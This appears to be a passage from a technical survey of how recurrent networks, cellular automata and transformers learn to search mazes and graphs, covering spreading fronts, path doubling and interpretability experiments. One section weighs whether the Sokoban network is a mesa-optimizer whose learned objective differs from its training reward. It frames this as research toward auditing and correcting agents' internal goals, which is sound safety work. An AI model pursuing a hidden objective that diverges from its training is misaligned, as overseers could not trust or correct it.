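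Probes on untrained networks would also provide a stronger baseline. Bush and colleagues compared their probes with ones that read at most a 3×3 patch of the visible board. But repeated convolutions mix information from a much wider area even when the weights are random, so a probe on an untrained network might predict some of the player's moves. The difference in accuracy between probes on the trained and untrained networks would measure how much training contributed.

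### How general the learned procedure is

People who call a network's search "general" may mean that it works on unfamiliar or larger boards, that it would still work if the rules changed, or that it could be applied to other tasks. The evidence for these three claims differs greatly.

The Sokoban network does well on unfamiliar boards. Guez and colleagues trained DRC(3,3) on levels with four boxes and tested it with seven, and its performance fell by only 3.5%. Performance fell by 18.5% for the smaller DRC(1,1), and by 34% in the same kind of test for an earlier network with a built-in component for simulating future moves. DRC(3,3) also needed less varied training. When trained on only 10,000 levels, it solved 6.5% fewer new levels than training levels, while DRC(1,1) solved 33.5% fewer. Larger boards were harder for the network, but mainly because its signals faded over long distances.

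Changing the rules would be a more demanding test. A textbook search keeps the rules separate from the procedure that uses them:

```
repeat until a state solves the level:
    choose a state to expand
    for each move in legal_moves(state):
        add the state that the move leads to
```

To make the player in a search program pull boxes instead of pushing them, a programmer would rewrite only the `legal_moves` function. In the Sokoban network, the kernels that extend a route also contain the model of the moves, so there is no separate part to replace.

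To push a box down, the player has to stand on the square above it. Taufeeque and colleagues traced a kernel that turns a planned push into a planned step by copying the value for "box down" one square up, into a channel for the player's moves. If the player could only pull boxes, the player would need to stand on the square below, and the kernel would send the player to the wrong side. Training fixed the kernel's weights, and nothing on the board would indicate that the rule had changed.

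This limitation may come from the training and not from convolution. If the input marked the current rule and the training levels used both rules, a ConvLSTM's gates could in principle learn to switch between two sets of channels. The network would still handle only the rules it was trained on. But a fixed model of the moves only makes search specific to one game and doesn't rule it out, since a chess program with the rules of chess written into its code still searches.

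For other tasks, the evidence concerns the architecture, not a single trained network. Guez and colleagues trained separate DRCs on several other games, using the training settings they had tuned on Sokoban and changing only the encoder to suit each game's images. In the 32×32 navigation task, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of levels after ten million steps, compared with 90% for a plain convolutional network.

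In Boxworld, the player uses coloured keys to open boxes with matching locks, and each key works only once, so opening the wrong box can make the level unsolvable. After 200 million steps, the DRC solved about 80% of levels and the best ResNet about 50%. A network designed to reason about relations between objects solved fewer than 10% by then, though it can learn the task with more training. In a small version of Pac-Man, the DRC learned faster than the ResNets and scored higher.

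The DRC achieved the best published scores of the time on three of five Atari games and competitive scores on the other two. Compared directly with ordinary LSTMs, it did much better on two games and about as well on the other three. It had 2.9 million weights, against 13.7 million for the LSTM with the same number of layers and ticks. Each DRC result was an average of only two training runs.

Boxworld is the most informative of these games about spreading fronts. A key may open a box on the far side of the board, so the order in which to open boxes doesn't follow a chain of adjacent squares. The DRC's success suggests that it can learn plans that are not simply routes, but Guez and colleagues didn't trace how it represents them.

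They concluded that the networks learn a planning algorithm "tailored to the domain". The design can therefore learn several games, but each trained network plays only the one it was trained on. Bush and colleagues regard it as an open question whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### The mesa-optimizer claim

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term mesa-optimizer. Under its definition, a system is an optimizer only if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. Taufeeque and colleagues write that no examples of mesa-optimizers existed at the time. Later researchers argued that transformers optimize internally when they fit a line to examples in their input, but Taufeeque and colleagues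 call this "hardly agentic behavior". They present the Sokoban network as proof that agentic mesa-optimizers exist, citing its planning process and learned value function.

Taufeeque and colleagues also argue that this value function differs from the training reward because it ignores route length, but they consider the difference benign. The network has a separate output that predicts future reward, which training uses to evaluate the player's moves. That output must account for the number of moves left, and they think it probably counts the active squares in the path channels.

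A sceptic who attributes the spreading to the architecture could accept all these measurements and still reject the label "mesa-optimizer". Convolution makes it easy to copy a value to the next square, so what looks like a model of the moves may be the easiest way to pass a signal along. The supposed value function is the strength of that signal, and the preference for short routes comes largely from the limit on how far a signal can travel in one convolution. If a mesa-optimizer needs only signals that spread and compete, the digit automaton, which doesn't pursue anything, might also qualify.

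The architecture doesn't force the network to prune routes or choose between plans. Directions did not compete at the start of training, and blocking the negative values at a wall stopped the network from giving up a failed route. Convolution and recurrence alone therefore don't explain the parts of the process that most resemble search.

This answers the claim that the architecture alone explains the behavior, but not the complaint that the criteria are too loose, because the digit automaton's competition is also learned. A better answer to that complaint is that the Sokoban network's competing values stand for actions. Several possible routes can be active together, the network keeps one, and researchers can change what the player later does by editing them. The digit automaton has no counterpart to this, so it is reasonable to say that the Sokoban network carries out a narrow kind of search.

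It is less clear whether the network explicitly represents an objective. Its channels mark the targets, routes start from those targets, and a route that joins a box to a target tends to win. But researchers haven't found a separate score that the network could apply to any given plan. In the experiment with head starts, the longer route won because its signal arrived more strongly, and that strength had little to do with how good the plan was. The objective may exist only in how routes form and compete.

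Researchers could test whether the network's goal is separate from its method of planning by looking for an edit that makes it choose one target over another but leaves its routes otherwise intact. Such an edit would show that the two are at least partly separate. If every attempt to change the goal also disrupted the routes, they would be hard to separate. Taufeeque and colleagues hope that researchers will eventually be able to find, audit and correct the goals of language-model agents that search internally. That hope would have less support if the network's goal couldn't be separated from its planning.

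## The same mazes solved with and without a limit on distance

If fronts appear because each update reaches only neighbouring squares, they should disappear in a network without that limit. Etcheverry and colleagues tested their neural cellular automaton and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a small looped transformer in which each update can use information from every square, on the same 1,000 mazes. The two solved almost the same number, with the automaton taking about 42 steps on average and TRM about three. However, the networks differ in many ways besides how far each update reaches.

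### A strictly local network

The automaton for mazes without loops has one cell per square, and each cell holds 16 numbers. At every iteration, each cell combines its numbers with those of its eight neighbours through four learned 3×3 kernels. A small dense network then turns the result into a change, which the cell adds to its numbers. The automaton has about 10,000 weights. Each cell has a 20% chance of skipping an iteration, so the cells update in a random order.

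The numbers on a wall square stay fixed at a code for "wall", so no signal can pass through it. A front in this automaton would therefore follow the corridors whatever the weights were, whereas the Sokoban network had to learn during training to stop routes at walls. A signal can still step diagonally from one open square to another, even between two walls that touch only at their corners.

Training on 9×9 mazes took about three minutes. The automaton needed 13,000 iterations and about 12 trillion arithmetic operations per maze to solve all the 201×201 mazes, compared with 522 trillion operations for the network of Bansal and colleagues.

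The large number of iterations follows from the design. In a corridor one square wide, a front advances only when the next cell happens to update, so it covers 0.8 squares per iteration on average, or slightly more where it can cut corners. In 13,000 iterations it can travel about 10,000 squares. The largest mazes have very long dead ends, which the automaton has to explore and then clear.

The waves that run back from the dead ends resemble dead-end filling, which could solve these mazes without the expanding front that precedes the waves. Neither the task nor the limit on distance requires that front, so something else in the design or training must favour it.

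In another experiment, Etcheverry and colleagues halved the update rate of every cell with a high-confidence answer. The automaton then needed 29% more iterations but 29% fewer cell updates. When the researchers erased circular patches of its state halfway through a run, the active cells were in the damaged patches and at the end of the retreating front, while finished stretches of the route stayed mostly inactive.

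### What training had to add

Etcheverry and colleagues trained versions of the automaton without some parts of their training method. They found that replaying earlier states and disturbing them were both critical for solving puzzles larger or harder than those in training. The kernels reached equally far in every version, so locality alone did not produce the ability to handle larger mazes.

For replay, the researchers kept a store of partly solved mazes. They drew a batch from the store, replaced about a quarter of the batch with fresh mazes, ran the automaton for 100 iterations, adjusted the weights and put the resulting states back. On average, a maze went through four runs before a fresh one replaced it. The automaton therefore learned to continue from states about 400 iterations old, although each weight adjustment was computed from only the latest 100. The progressive loss of Bansal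 and colleagues serves a similar purpose.

The disturbances took three forms:

- In a tenth of iterations, random noise changed the state of about a fifth of the cells.
- In a tenth of the mazes drawn, circular patches of the state went back to zero before the run.
- In another tenth, a different maze and its solution replaced the current ones while the old state remained, so the automaton had to abandon an answer that no longer fitted the walls.

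Updating the cells in random order also helped, mainly on Sudoku. Etcheverry and colleagues suggest that this breaks symmetries between cells that would otherwise all change in the same way at once.

Training also penalized errors at every iteration of a run, not just the last. This rewards a network for getting squares right early and may be one reason its output shows a partial solution that grows.

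### Attention limited to neighbouring squares

Attention can reach further than convolution, and it also selects its inputs by their content. For Sudoku, Etcheverry and colleagues first gave their automaton attention over the 3×3 neighbourhood, so that it differed from convolution only in how it selected inputs.

After training, the attention weights depended on a neighbour's relative position, not on its contents. They also looked the same after 50, 100 and 150 iterations. The researchers then replaced attention with weights that were learned directly in training and fixed during each run. With these weights, the automaton learned faster and solved more puzzles in three training runs on each of two Sudoku benchmarks.

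When attention was limited to nine squares, choosing among them by content apparently didn't help the network, and attention came to work much like convolution. The match isn't exact, because the fixed weights can differ from one square of the board to another. The researchers also didn't repeat the test on mazes, where selecting by content might help more. But the result suggests that the distance over which information can travel in one step may matter more than whether the network uses convolution or attention.

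### The Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, introduced TRM as a simpler form of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has two four-layer transformers and 27 million weights. TRM has a single two-layer transformer with 7 million weights and runs it repeatedly. It keeps two states for every square, an answer state, from which it decodes its output, and a latent state for intermediate work. On mazes, the version that Etcheverry and colleagues tested runs as follows:

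```
repeat 16 times:
    repeat 3 times:
        repeat 4 times:
            latent = network( latent, answer, maze )
        answer = network( answer, latent )
```

Training applies the loss at the end of each of the 16 rounds, after three more updates to the answer state. Both kinds of update use the same weights. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) matched TRM's accuracy on mazes with one state and one kind of update, so the split into two states is not essential there.

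The Maze-Hard benchmark has 1,000 training mazes and 1,000 test mazes of 30×30 squares, with solution paths at least 110 long. TRM solved 85.3% of the test mazes and HRM solved 74.5%. When Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced TRM's attention with a dense layer across all squares, the network had 19 million weights and solved none of the mazes, although the same change improved its results on Sudoku. Repeated computation and unlimited reach are therefore not enough to solve these mazes. Jolicoeur-Martineau suggests that the dense layer, which doesn't share weights across squares, had too much capacity for boards of this size.

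### The comparison of solving times

For Maze-Hard, Etcheverry and colleagues trained a larger automaton with 41,000 weights. It solved 790 of the test mazes and TRM solved 787. On the 679 mazes that both solved, the automaton took an average of 42.3 steps and TRM took 3.3. In an example the researchers plotted, TRM's output reached the solution in two steps, with no front moving along the corridors.

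Solving time is the earliest step at which the decoded output matches the reference path on every square and stays correct until the run ends. This requirement is stricter for the automaton because its run is longer and its updates are random. If it finds the path at step 42, it has to keep it for another 158 steps, while TRM's whole run has only 48. A late error on one square would move the automaton's solving time to the step where it corrected that error.

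The steps also differ greatly in size. One TRM step consists of four updates of the latent state followed by one update of the answer state, and each update passes through two attention layers. The table converts the average solving times into other units, using this schedule and the operation counts that Etcheverry and colleagues report.

| Work done before the solution | TRM | Automaton |
|---|---|---|
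| Counted steps | 3.3 | 42.3 |
| Passes through the network | about 17 | about 42 |
| Layers that carry information between squares | about 33 | about 42 |
| Arithmetic operations | about 263 billion | about 3.2 billion |

The automaton takes 13 times as many counted steps as TRM. However, the two use a similar number of layers that carry information between squares, and the automaton does about an eightieth as much arithmetic. The gap in counted steps is therefore a poor measure of how much sequential work each network does.

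TRM also has about 170 times as many weights and was trained on a different schedule. Its training rewards a correct answer at the end of the first round, after three answer updates, which is close to its average solving time of 3.3. The automaton was trained on stretches of 128 iterations, often starting from replayed states, so its training did less to favor finishing within a few steps. These schedules could explain some of the difference in solving time.

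Another difficulty is that these mazes often have several equally short paths, but only the one that an A* search program found counts as correct. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained TRM on rotated and reflected copies of each maze. A rotated path is still a shortest path, but it may not be the one the program would choose in the rotated maze, so the training labels can contradict one another. Etcheverry and colleagues left out these copies for this reason.

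With reference paths from breadth-first search instead, and with rotated copies, the automaton's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 94.7%. Many apparent failures were probably valid routes that differed from the reference. The 86.6% figure conflicts with the 790 out of 1,000 mazes in the comparison with TRM, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

This comparison used a copy of TRM that other people had trained, because no official trained version was available. The copy solved 78.7% of the mazes, below the published 85.3%. A better copy might have a different solving time, but it would be unlikely to need 40 answer updates.

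### How 42 steps can solve a path of 110 moves

The automaton's average solving time looks too short for a front that advances one square per iteration. Part of the explanation is that signals can move diagonally while the player cannot:

```
 S  .  #  #
 #  .  .  #
 #  #  .  G
```

The player needs four moves to get from S to the square just left of G, but a signal can get there in two diagonal steps. On a 110-move path that turned at every square, a signal would take 55 steps, and on a straighter path it would take more. Random skipping slows it further. A signal therefore can't travel the length of a 110-move path in 42 iterations unless there is a shortcut between walls that touch at a corner.

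If a plan spreads from both ends of the maze, each front has to cover only half the distance, or 28 diagonal steps at best. The network can also fill in dead ends in all parts of the board at once.

In an example from Etcheverry and colleagues, the automaton had settled the unambiguous stretches of the path after 15 iterations. It then completed a valid route that was too long, replaced part of it with a shorter stretch and finally reached a shortest path. The last changes were choices between ways round a loop, which require information to travel around the loop but not along the entire route.

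Even with a strict limit on distance, solving time does not measure path length. The automaton finished sooner than a single breadth-first front from the start would have. Its output shows many local processes running at once, some of which must wait for signals from far away, though many do not.

### Inside the recursive models

The decoded output may not show a front that exists in the latent state. In TRM, intermediate results reach the output only through the answer state, which Glass and colleagues describe as slow and delayed. TRM makes four latent updates, with eight attention layers, before each new answer, and a route could grow during those updates without appearing in the output.

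In *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, Miyanishi and Morimura (2026) added noise to the state of one square on the solution path and measured how much of the resulting change stayed on that square and its immediate neighbours along the path. If the change spread evenly over the path, that share would be 2.6%.

For TRM's latent state, an average of 3.2% of the change stayed nearby across 50 mazes, so the noise affected the whole route almost evenly. The share was 3.9% from one cycle's answer state to the next, but 58% within a single update of the answer state. The 58% includes the disturbed square itself, which keeps part of any disturbance because the network's layers add their results to their input. A high share therefore need not mean that information moves to the next square.

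These measurements are evidence against a hidden front in the latent state, because such a front should affect nearby squares first. But they show only how widely a disturbance spreads, not what useful information it carries. A small local part of the state could determine the route, while weak effects on distant squares are irrelevant to it.

Two 2026 papers also studied HRM on the same benchmark. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* found that when the network succeeded, it nearly always reached the solution in the earliest of its 16 rounds. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang found that solutions largely stopped changing after the first recurrent update. They suggest that the network can form most of the route at once because it has access to the whole maze from the start.

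Their experiments also indicate that HRM keeps the unfinished route in its low-level state, the counterpart of TRM's latent state. When they replaced this state with the one from another maze, the share of valid paths fell by 43 to 56 percentage points from the fourth step onwards. Replacing the high-level state, from which HRM decodes its answer, had little effect until the final output. Examining only the decoded answers could therefore miss much of how a route forms.

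Probes alone would not settle the matter. Rodrigues and Kang used probes to read from HRM's states whether a square lay on the path and whether the path was valid, but removing the patterns the probes used had effects similar to removing random ones. In the Sokoban network, editing with the probes' patterns did change the route the player took.

### An experiment that changes only the reach

Lee and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of reach by comparing 3×3 and 11×11 kernels in otherwise similar networks. But a larger kernel also has more weights, and they measured accuracy without examining how activity spread.

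A cleaner experiment would train several copies of TRM that differ only in how far each square can attend. In one copy, each square could attend only to the 3×3 block around it, in others to a 5×5 or 11×11 block, and in the last to the whole board. Blocking attention to distant squares doesn't change the number of weights. All copies would use the same mazes, training schedule and maximum number of updates, and any shortest path would count as correct.

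The researchers would need to record the states after every layer, because TRM's counted steps are too coarse. With a 3×3 neighbourhood, information can cross ten squares in the ten attention layers of one counted step, and 30 squares in three steps, which is enough to span the board if walls don't block it. Even a strictly local TRM could therefore solve some mazes in about three counted steps.

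Freezing the walls, as in the automaton, would force signals to go round them. This could itself produce a front that follows the corridors, so the experiment would need versions with and without frozen walls. In the copies with a wider reach, researchers could also check whether attention stays near each square even though it can go further. *One Model, Two Roles* (2026) studies a recurrent transformer on 30×30 mazes and compares its attention within neighbourhoods of up to 5×5 squares with its attention elsewhere.

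If a front appeared in the 3×3 copy and weakened in copies with larger neighbourhoods, the limit on distance would be the likely cause. If the copy with full attention also extended its route one square per layer, the task or training would have to favour local steps, since the architecture doesn't require them. If the 3×3 copy found its routes without a front, the front in the automaton would probably depend on its frozen walls, random updates or training method.

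## How transformers find paths

With 3×3 kernels, a signal needs at least 64 convolutions to travel 64 squares. Attention can carry it that far in one layer, so a transformer doesn't have to extend a route square by square. It still has to identify which distant positions matter, and on a long path this takes several layers. How many depends on whether the network follows the path one step at a time or joins stretches it has already computed.

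### Path doubling

In a corridor of 65 squares, numbered 0 to 64, the goal is at square 64. Each square starts with a record of the next square towards the goal. In every round, each square looks up the last square in its record and adds that square's record to its own. The table shows how square 0's record grows.

| Round | Square 0 reads from | Its record now reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1 |
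| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 16 | 32 |
| 6 | 32 | 64 |

Attention suits this procedure because it selects positions by their content. If each square's state includes its own number, square 0 can attend to the square whose number matches the end of its record, wherever that square is.

Doubling has to update all the squares at once. Square 0 can extend its reach from square 32 to square 64 in round 6 only because square 32 already has its own 32-step record. A front that advances one square per round takes 64 rounds to cover the corridor, but it needs to update only one new square each time. Doubling takes 6 rounds but updates at least 32 squares in each, so it saves time by doing more work in parallel.

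A square at a junction has more than one possible next square, so its record has to be the set of all squares it can reach within a certain number of steps. Each round merges these sets. The distance still doubles with each round, but the sets can grow large, so each position needs enough memory to hold them.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a transformer that works this way. Two layers prepare records that cover one step, each further layer doubles their reach, and a last layer produces the output. The reach doubles because any path of up to 2r steps can be split into two parts of at most r steps each. If every record covers r steps, the starting point's record covers the first part and the record at the split covers the second. A 64-step path needs six doubling layers, for a total of nine layers.

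A layer can more than double the distance that a position's record covers. If two positions each have a record of everything within r steps and the areas they cover touch, the positions can be up to 2r steps apart. When one copies the other's record, its own then extends to places up to 3r steps away. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) proves that tripling is the maximum for the transformers it analyses. At that rate, four layers cover 81 steps.

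### Logarithmic depth and its assumptions

Doubling means the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the path length. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved a general result of this kind by comparing transformers with groups of computers that work in parallel. In every round, each computer processes the contents of its small memory and can then send messages to any of the others. A transformer can simulate R such rounds with R + 1 layers.

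Computer scientists already had a parallel method for finding which parts of a graph are connected. In a maze, it would show whether a route connects two squares. If no two connected nodes are more than D steps apart, the method needs a number of rounds proportional to log D, so a transformer needs only that many layers. A graph network that passes messages along the edges needs a number of rounds that grows with D itself.

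The proof allows each position to compute any function of its own state between attention steps. The size of that state can grow with the input length N, but more slowly than N, and each number has about log N bits of precision. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

Whether transformers could work with much less than logarithmic depth depends on an unproven conjecture about parallel computers. The conjecture is that computers with limited memory need a number of rounds proportional to log N to tell one ring of N nodes from two separate rings of N/2 nodes. Every small neighbourhood looks the same in both. If the conjecture is true, then according to *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024), a transformer can use less than logarithmic depth only if its states are about as large as the whole input or it has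 an enormous number of extra blank positions to work in.

In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) obtained a similar result for looped transformers. One fixed set of weights can solve connectivity for graphs of any size if the network repeats its middle layers about log n times for an input of length n. They use idealized attention, in which each position reads only from the highest-scoring positions and weights them equally. They also add a learned mask that selects which parts of the state each layer sees.

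Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough for graphs of up to 128 nodes, fewer than the 144 squares on a 12×12 board, and that 80 layers are enough for 2.1 billion nodes. Both figures equal 18 layers plus two for each doubling of the number of nodes, starting from one. The construction guarantees that these depths are enough, but a trained network might need fewer layers. Merrill and Sabharwal's training experiments tested a different task, recognizing patterns in strings, and the depth that networks needed in practice for that task closely matched the theory.

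Sanford and colleagues also trained transformers on a pointer-following task. In its basic form, the task is to find an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and read the symbol after it. The full task repeats this k times. In theory, this requires a number of layers proportional to log k. The trained networks showed the same threshold and learned a solution similar to the theoretical one.

When a network is learning connectivity, the training data can lead it away from this method. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* identifies a shortcut that raises the score for every pair of nodes, whether or not a path joins them. This lowers the error on connected graphs but raises it on graphs with separate parts, so a training set with too many connected graphs favors the shortcut.

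### A transformer that climbs one edge per layer

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million weights to find paths in binary trees of 16 nodes. Its input is a shuffled list of the tree's edges, followed by the goal and the root. It outputs the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. After training on 150,000 trees, it got the entire path right on 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

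Here is a smaller tree, with root A and goal G:

```
     A
    / \
   B   C
      / \
     D   E
        / \
       F   G
```

The first layer brings the two ends of each edge together at one position and copies G to the last position, where the network produces its output. The second layer finds the edge that ends in G and copies its upper end, E, to the last position. The third layer finds C in the same way, and the fourth finds A. The network can then output C as the first step from the root. It runs all its layers again to choose the next step.

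The network therefore climbs one edge per layer, although attention would allow it to go faster. To check this, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the output of an attention head with its output on a different tree that had the same node at that height above the goal. If the head only supplied that node, the replacement should have made no difference. For paths of up to five edges, the network kept close to 100% of its performance.

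Six layers can climb at most five edges, because the first layer only prepares the edges. On longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes and stores these pieces of path at input positions it no longer needs for anything else. The last layers join them to the piece that starts at the goal. Brinkmann and colleagues found that overwriting the stored pieces had no effect on paths of up to four edges, little effect at five, and a significant effect on longer paths.

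The network also has a fallback that improves its guess when its other methods fail. It finds the children of the current node and favours those that have children of their own, since a childless node is a dead end unless it is the goal.

Training can thus produce step-by-step chaining without convolution. The steps are local in the tree but not always in the input, where two edges that meet at a node can be far apart, so attention may have to span the whole list to climb one edge. Trees also make chaining easy, because each node has only one parent and there is never a choice on the way up. Brinkmann and colleagues analysed a single network, and they studied it in detail only on edge lists ordered from the leaves to the root.

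### Merging sets of reachable nodes

Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, studied graphs without cycles, where paths can branch and rejoin. Their networks receive a list of one-way edges, a start and a goal, and must output the next node on a path to the goal. The main network has six layers with one attention head each and receives graphs of up to 41 nodes.

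Whether the network learned to search depended on the training graphs. In ordinary random graphs, a network rarely has to look more than one or two steps ahead to choose the right branch, so a network trained on them did badly when it had to look further. Saparov and colleagues then generated graphs that required each number of steps equally often and removed clues that would let a network guess. Trained on 883 million of these examples, a network of the same design was nearly perfect on all three kinds of test graph.

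The researchers worked out the transformer's method by changing individual attention weights and observing which changes affected the answer. They then traced how information about each node on the path reached the output. In almost all of the 2,000 graphs they examined, the network built a set for each node, containing nodes that it could reach or that could reach it, and enlarged these sets from layer to layer by merging them. The analysis found no such pattern in an untrained network, which shows that the merging came from training. The main Sokoban experiments lack this kind of baseline.

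The sets did not double at every layer, however. Many merges joined sets smaller than the largest available. Saparov and colleagues explain that the network had more layers than it needed for these graphs, so training did not require it to merge as efficiently as possible. A network trained to look at most 12 steps ahead also managed 13 and 14 steps, but no more. Attention allows doubling, but a trained network may merge only as fast as its training data requires.

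The share of eight-layer networks that learned the training task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew, with 14 training runs for each graph size. Making the networks larger didn't reduce the training they needed, at least for graphs of 31 nodes. These were small networks, and Saparov and colleagues leave open whether much larger models, looped transformers or a gradual increase in difficulty would do better.

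### Transformers trained on mazes

For mazes, there is less evidence about individual attention heads. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier research on transformers trained to solve mazes. Some of these networks have "adjacency heads", attention heads that follow the maze's connections. Researchers could also read those connections from the network's state at a single position.

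An adjacency head could serve the same purpose as a 3×3 kernel that stops at walls, though the network had to learn which squares are neighbours. Finding such a head doesn't establish that the network extends a route one square per layer, because chaining and doubling both start with knowing which squares connect. With the whole map at one position, the network could even work out the route there.

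*TACIT* (Medeiros, 2026) describes a maze solver in which the whole route appears at the same moment. The solver is a diffusion-style transformer with about 20 million weights, trained on a million pairs of pictures. It turns a picture of an unsolved maze into a picture of the solution through a series of small changes. Medeiros divided the routes in 20 test mazes into a beginning, a middle and an end, and in all 20 the three parts first appeared at the same timestep. With time running from 0 to 1, none of the route was detectable up to 0.68, 24.8% was detectable at 0.70, and 99.6% at 0.72. Medeiros concludes that the network doesn't build the route sequentially.

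But at every timestep, the picture passes through all eight transformer blocks, each with its own attention. The network divides the picture into an 8×8 grid of patches, so eight blocks could carry a signal from one side to the other even if each block passed it only to the next patch. The network could therefore work out the route piece by piece within the first timestep, and the series of pictures would not show it.

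The way the pictures change could also explain why the route appears all at once. In training, the network sees blends of the two pictures:

```
picture at time t = (1 − t) × unsolved maze + t × solved maze
```

Squares on the route change from white to red, so their green and blue values fall from 1 to 0. If the network predicts the right change from the start, both values equal 1 − t everywhere on the route and reach 0.3 at time 0.70. A test that counts a pixel as red when both values are below about 0.3 would detect the entire route at that moment, whatever its shape or length.

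Two other findings fit this explanation. Medeiros describes a faint pink colour along the whole route before time 0.3, when his measurement still detects nothing. Solving the maze in 5 timesteps gives almost the same overlap with the correct route as using 100 (0.969 compared with 0.973), so the later timesteps contribute little to finding the route.

Even if the measurement were reliable, 20 successes out of 20 would be compatible with exceptions in up to about 14% of mazes, at the 95% confidence level. All 20 come from one trained network. Testing more mazes would narrow that range but wouldn't show how the route forms. To see that, researchers would have to examine the state after each of the eight blocks, beginning with the first timestep.

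### Fronts in looped transformers

A looped transformer can have a front of correct answers that moves forward one position per loop. Zhou and colleagues found this in networks that imitate a simple machine with four to eight states. The input contains a table of the machine's rules, followed by up to 32 symbols. Each symbol, together with the current state, determines the next state and an output. The network repeats a two-layer block once per symbol, and its answer for position k first becomes correct after loop k.

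Attention allows a faster pace. A transformer can combine the effects of two neighbouring symbols into a single table, then combine the tables of two neighbouring pairs, so five rounds of merging could cover 32 symbols. Merrill and Sabharwal's result for strings uses the same kind of merging.

The training schedule probably explains the front better. Zhou and colleagues started with one symbol and one loop and gradually added more of both. In their networks a position can't read from later symbols, so the first k positions of a long input go through the same computation as an input of length k. The network therefore had to produce the right answer at position k by loop k, and training didn't reward it for doing so sooner. Training with far fewer loops than symbols would show whether it could learn to merge instead. Looping alone doesn't produce a visible front, since the Tiny Recursive Model's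 maze solutions appeared in about three steps with no front.

The network's later answers depend on earlier symbols only through the state at the front. Zhou and colleagues replaced the state at position 8 after loop 8 with the state from another input whose symbols up to that point were different. In ten networks, they tested 237 pairs of inputs for which the replacement should change the later answers. Every answer from position 9 to position 32 matched the answer the machine would give from the new state.

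Answers behind the front could be lost in later loops. Networks trained only on the final answer always got it right at loop 32, but only 22% of the time at loop 64. Training on a randomly chosen position in each example raised accuracy at loop 64 to 99.8%.

Even when a position had reached a lasting answer, its state wasn't yet ready for other positions to use. Zhou and colleagues froze each position's state at the loop where its answer first became correct, and accuracy on the final answer fell from 100% to 4.1%. Freezing two loops later restored it to 99.8%. In networks trained with a different method, accuracy fell to 6.3%, and the freeze had to be delayed by four loops. The answers were already correct, because storing them outside the network and leaving the states alone preserved them all. Later positions evidently relied on updates to the earlier positions' states after those answers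 had appeared. The same test gave a similar result in a convolutional maze network.

This makes it harder to follow a front using decoded answers, because positions behind the front may look finished while their states are still changing in ways that matter. Zhou and colleagues couldn't tell what the extra updates do. The networks receive no count of the loops, and their only information about the order of the symbols comes from the fact that a position can't read from later ones, so the changing state may also keep track of timing or order.

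### Language models that write out their search

A language model can also solve a maze by writing out its steps. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token can depend on everything before it. The text therefore has an order even when the computation for each token doesn't spread across the maze. Consecutive steps don't have to involve neighbouring squares. For example, a model doing breadth-first search may write about a square in one corner and then one in the opposite corner.

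A transformer can write out intermediate steps instead of using more layers. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies Brinkmann's tree task with a single-layer transformer, which first writes the path from the goal up to the root and then writes it in reverse. Each written step needs only one look-up, but the text grows with the length of the path. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a logarithmic number of written steps isn't enough for connectivity in general, although a logarithmic number of loops is.

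Saparov and colleagues also trained networks to continue a partly written depth-first search, but writing out the search didn't remove the difficulties they had found. Although three layers were enough for every graph size they tested, larger graphs were still harder to learn, and larger networks didn't help.

A transformer can learn its order of exploration from the examples of search in its training data. In *Library of Layers (LoL)*, Rahmani, McLeish and colleagues (2026) trained a 360-million-weight transformer to write out five maze algorithms. The algorithms' written steps share a format and differ only in the order in which they explore the cells. At each stage, the network selects its next layer from a shared collection. When the researchers imposed the typical sequence of layers for one algorithm, the network followed that algorithm almost every time. The same weights could explore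 a maze in different orders, so the order of cells in the text doesn't show which order the architecture favours.

Other systems leave part of the search to an ordinary program. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026), in *Planning with Transformers*, run a small transformer in a loop with an external stack, a list in which the program adds and removes items only at the top. The transformer receives one instruction at a time and writes new ones. The stack stores the branches still to try, so the transformer doesn't have to hold them all in its own state. The system can perform depth-first search in mazes without loops, and its ability to go back from a dead end comes partly from the stack.

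General-purpose language models are less reliable on mazes. Li and colleagues tested four commercial models from 2025 on 50 mazes of each size, giving each maze either as a list of connected cells or as a grid of characters. When asked to reason step by step first, Gemini-2.5-Flash solved 86% of 5×5 mazes from the list but only 34% from the grid. The same instruction raised Claude-Haiku-4.5's success rate on the lists from almost zero to 78%.

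The gap between the two formats is too large for the small sample to explain. Li and colleagues take it as evidence against a robust internal model of space. It might also reflect a more basic difficulty, because the list gives the connections directly, while the model has to infer them from the grid's rows and columns. The scores in both formats may also be too low, because many of the mazes have several routes but an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the reference path. These results do not set a limit for newer models, and they don't show whether a route spreads inside the network before the model outputs it.

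### Which parts of the pattern carry over

Transformers can learn to take local steps, as Brinkmann's network and the adjacency heads did, but only local in the sense of following the connections in a maze or graph. Unlike a recurrent network, a standard transformer can chain only so many steps because it has a fixed number of layers for each output. If it advances one step per layer, a 32-layer network can't handle a 64-step path unless it merges pieces or writes out intermediate steps. The recurrent Sokoban network can keep extending a route over several moves. Routes that grow one square at a time should therefore be less common in transformers when paths are long compared with the number of layers.

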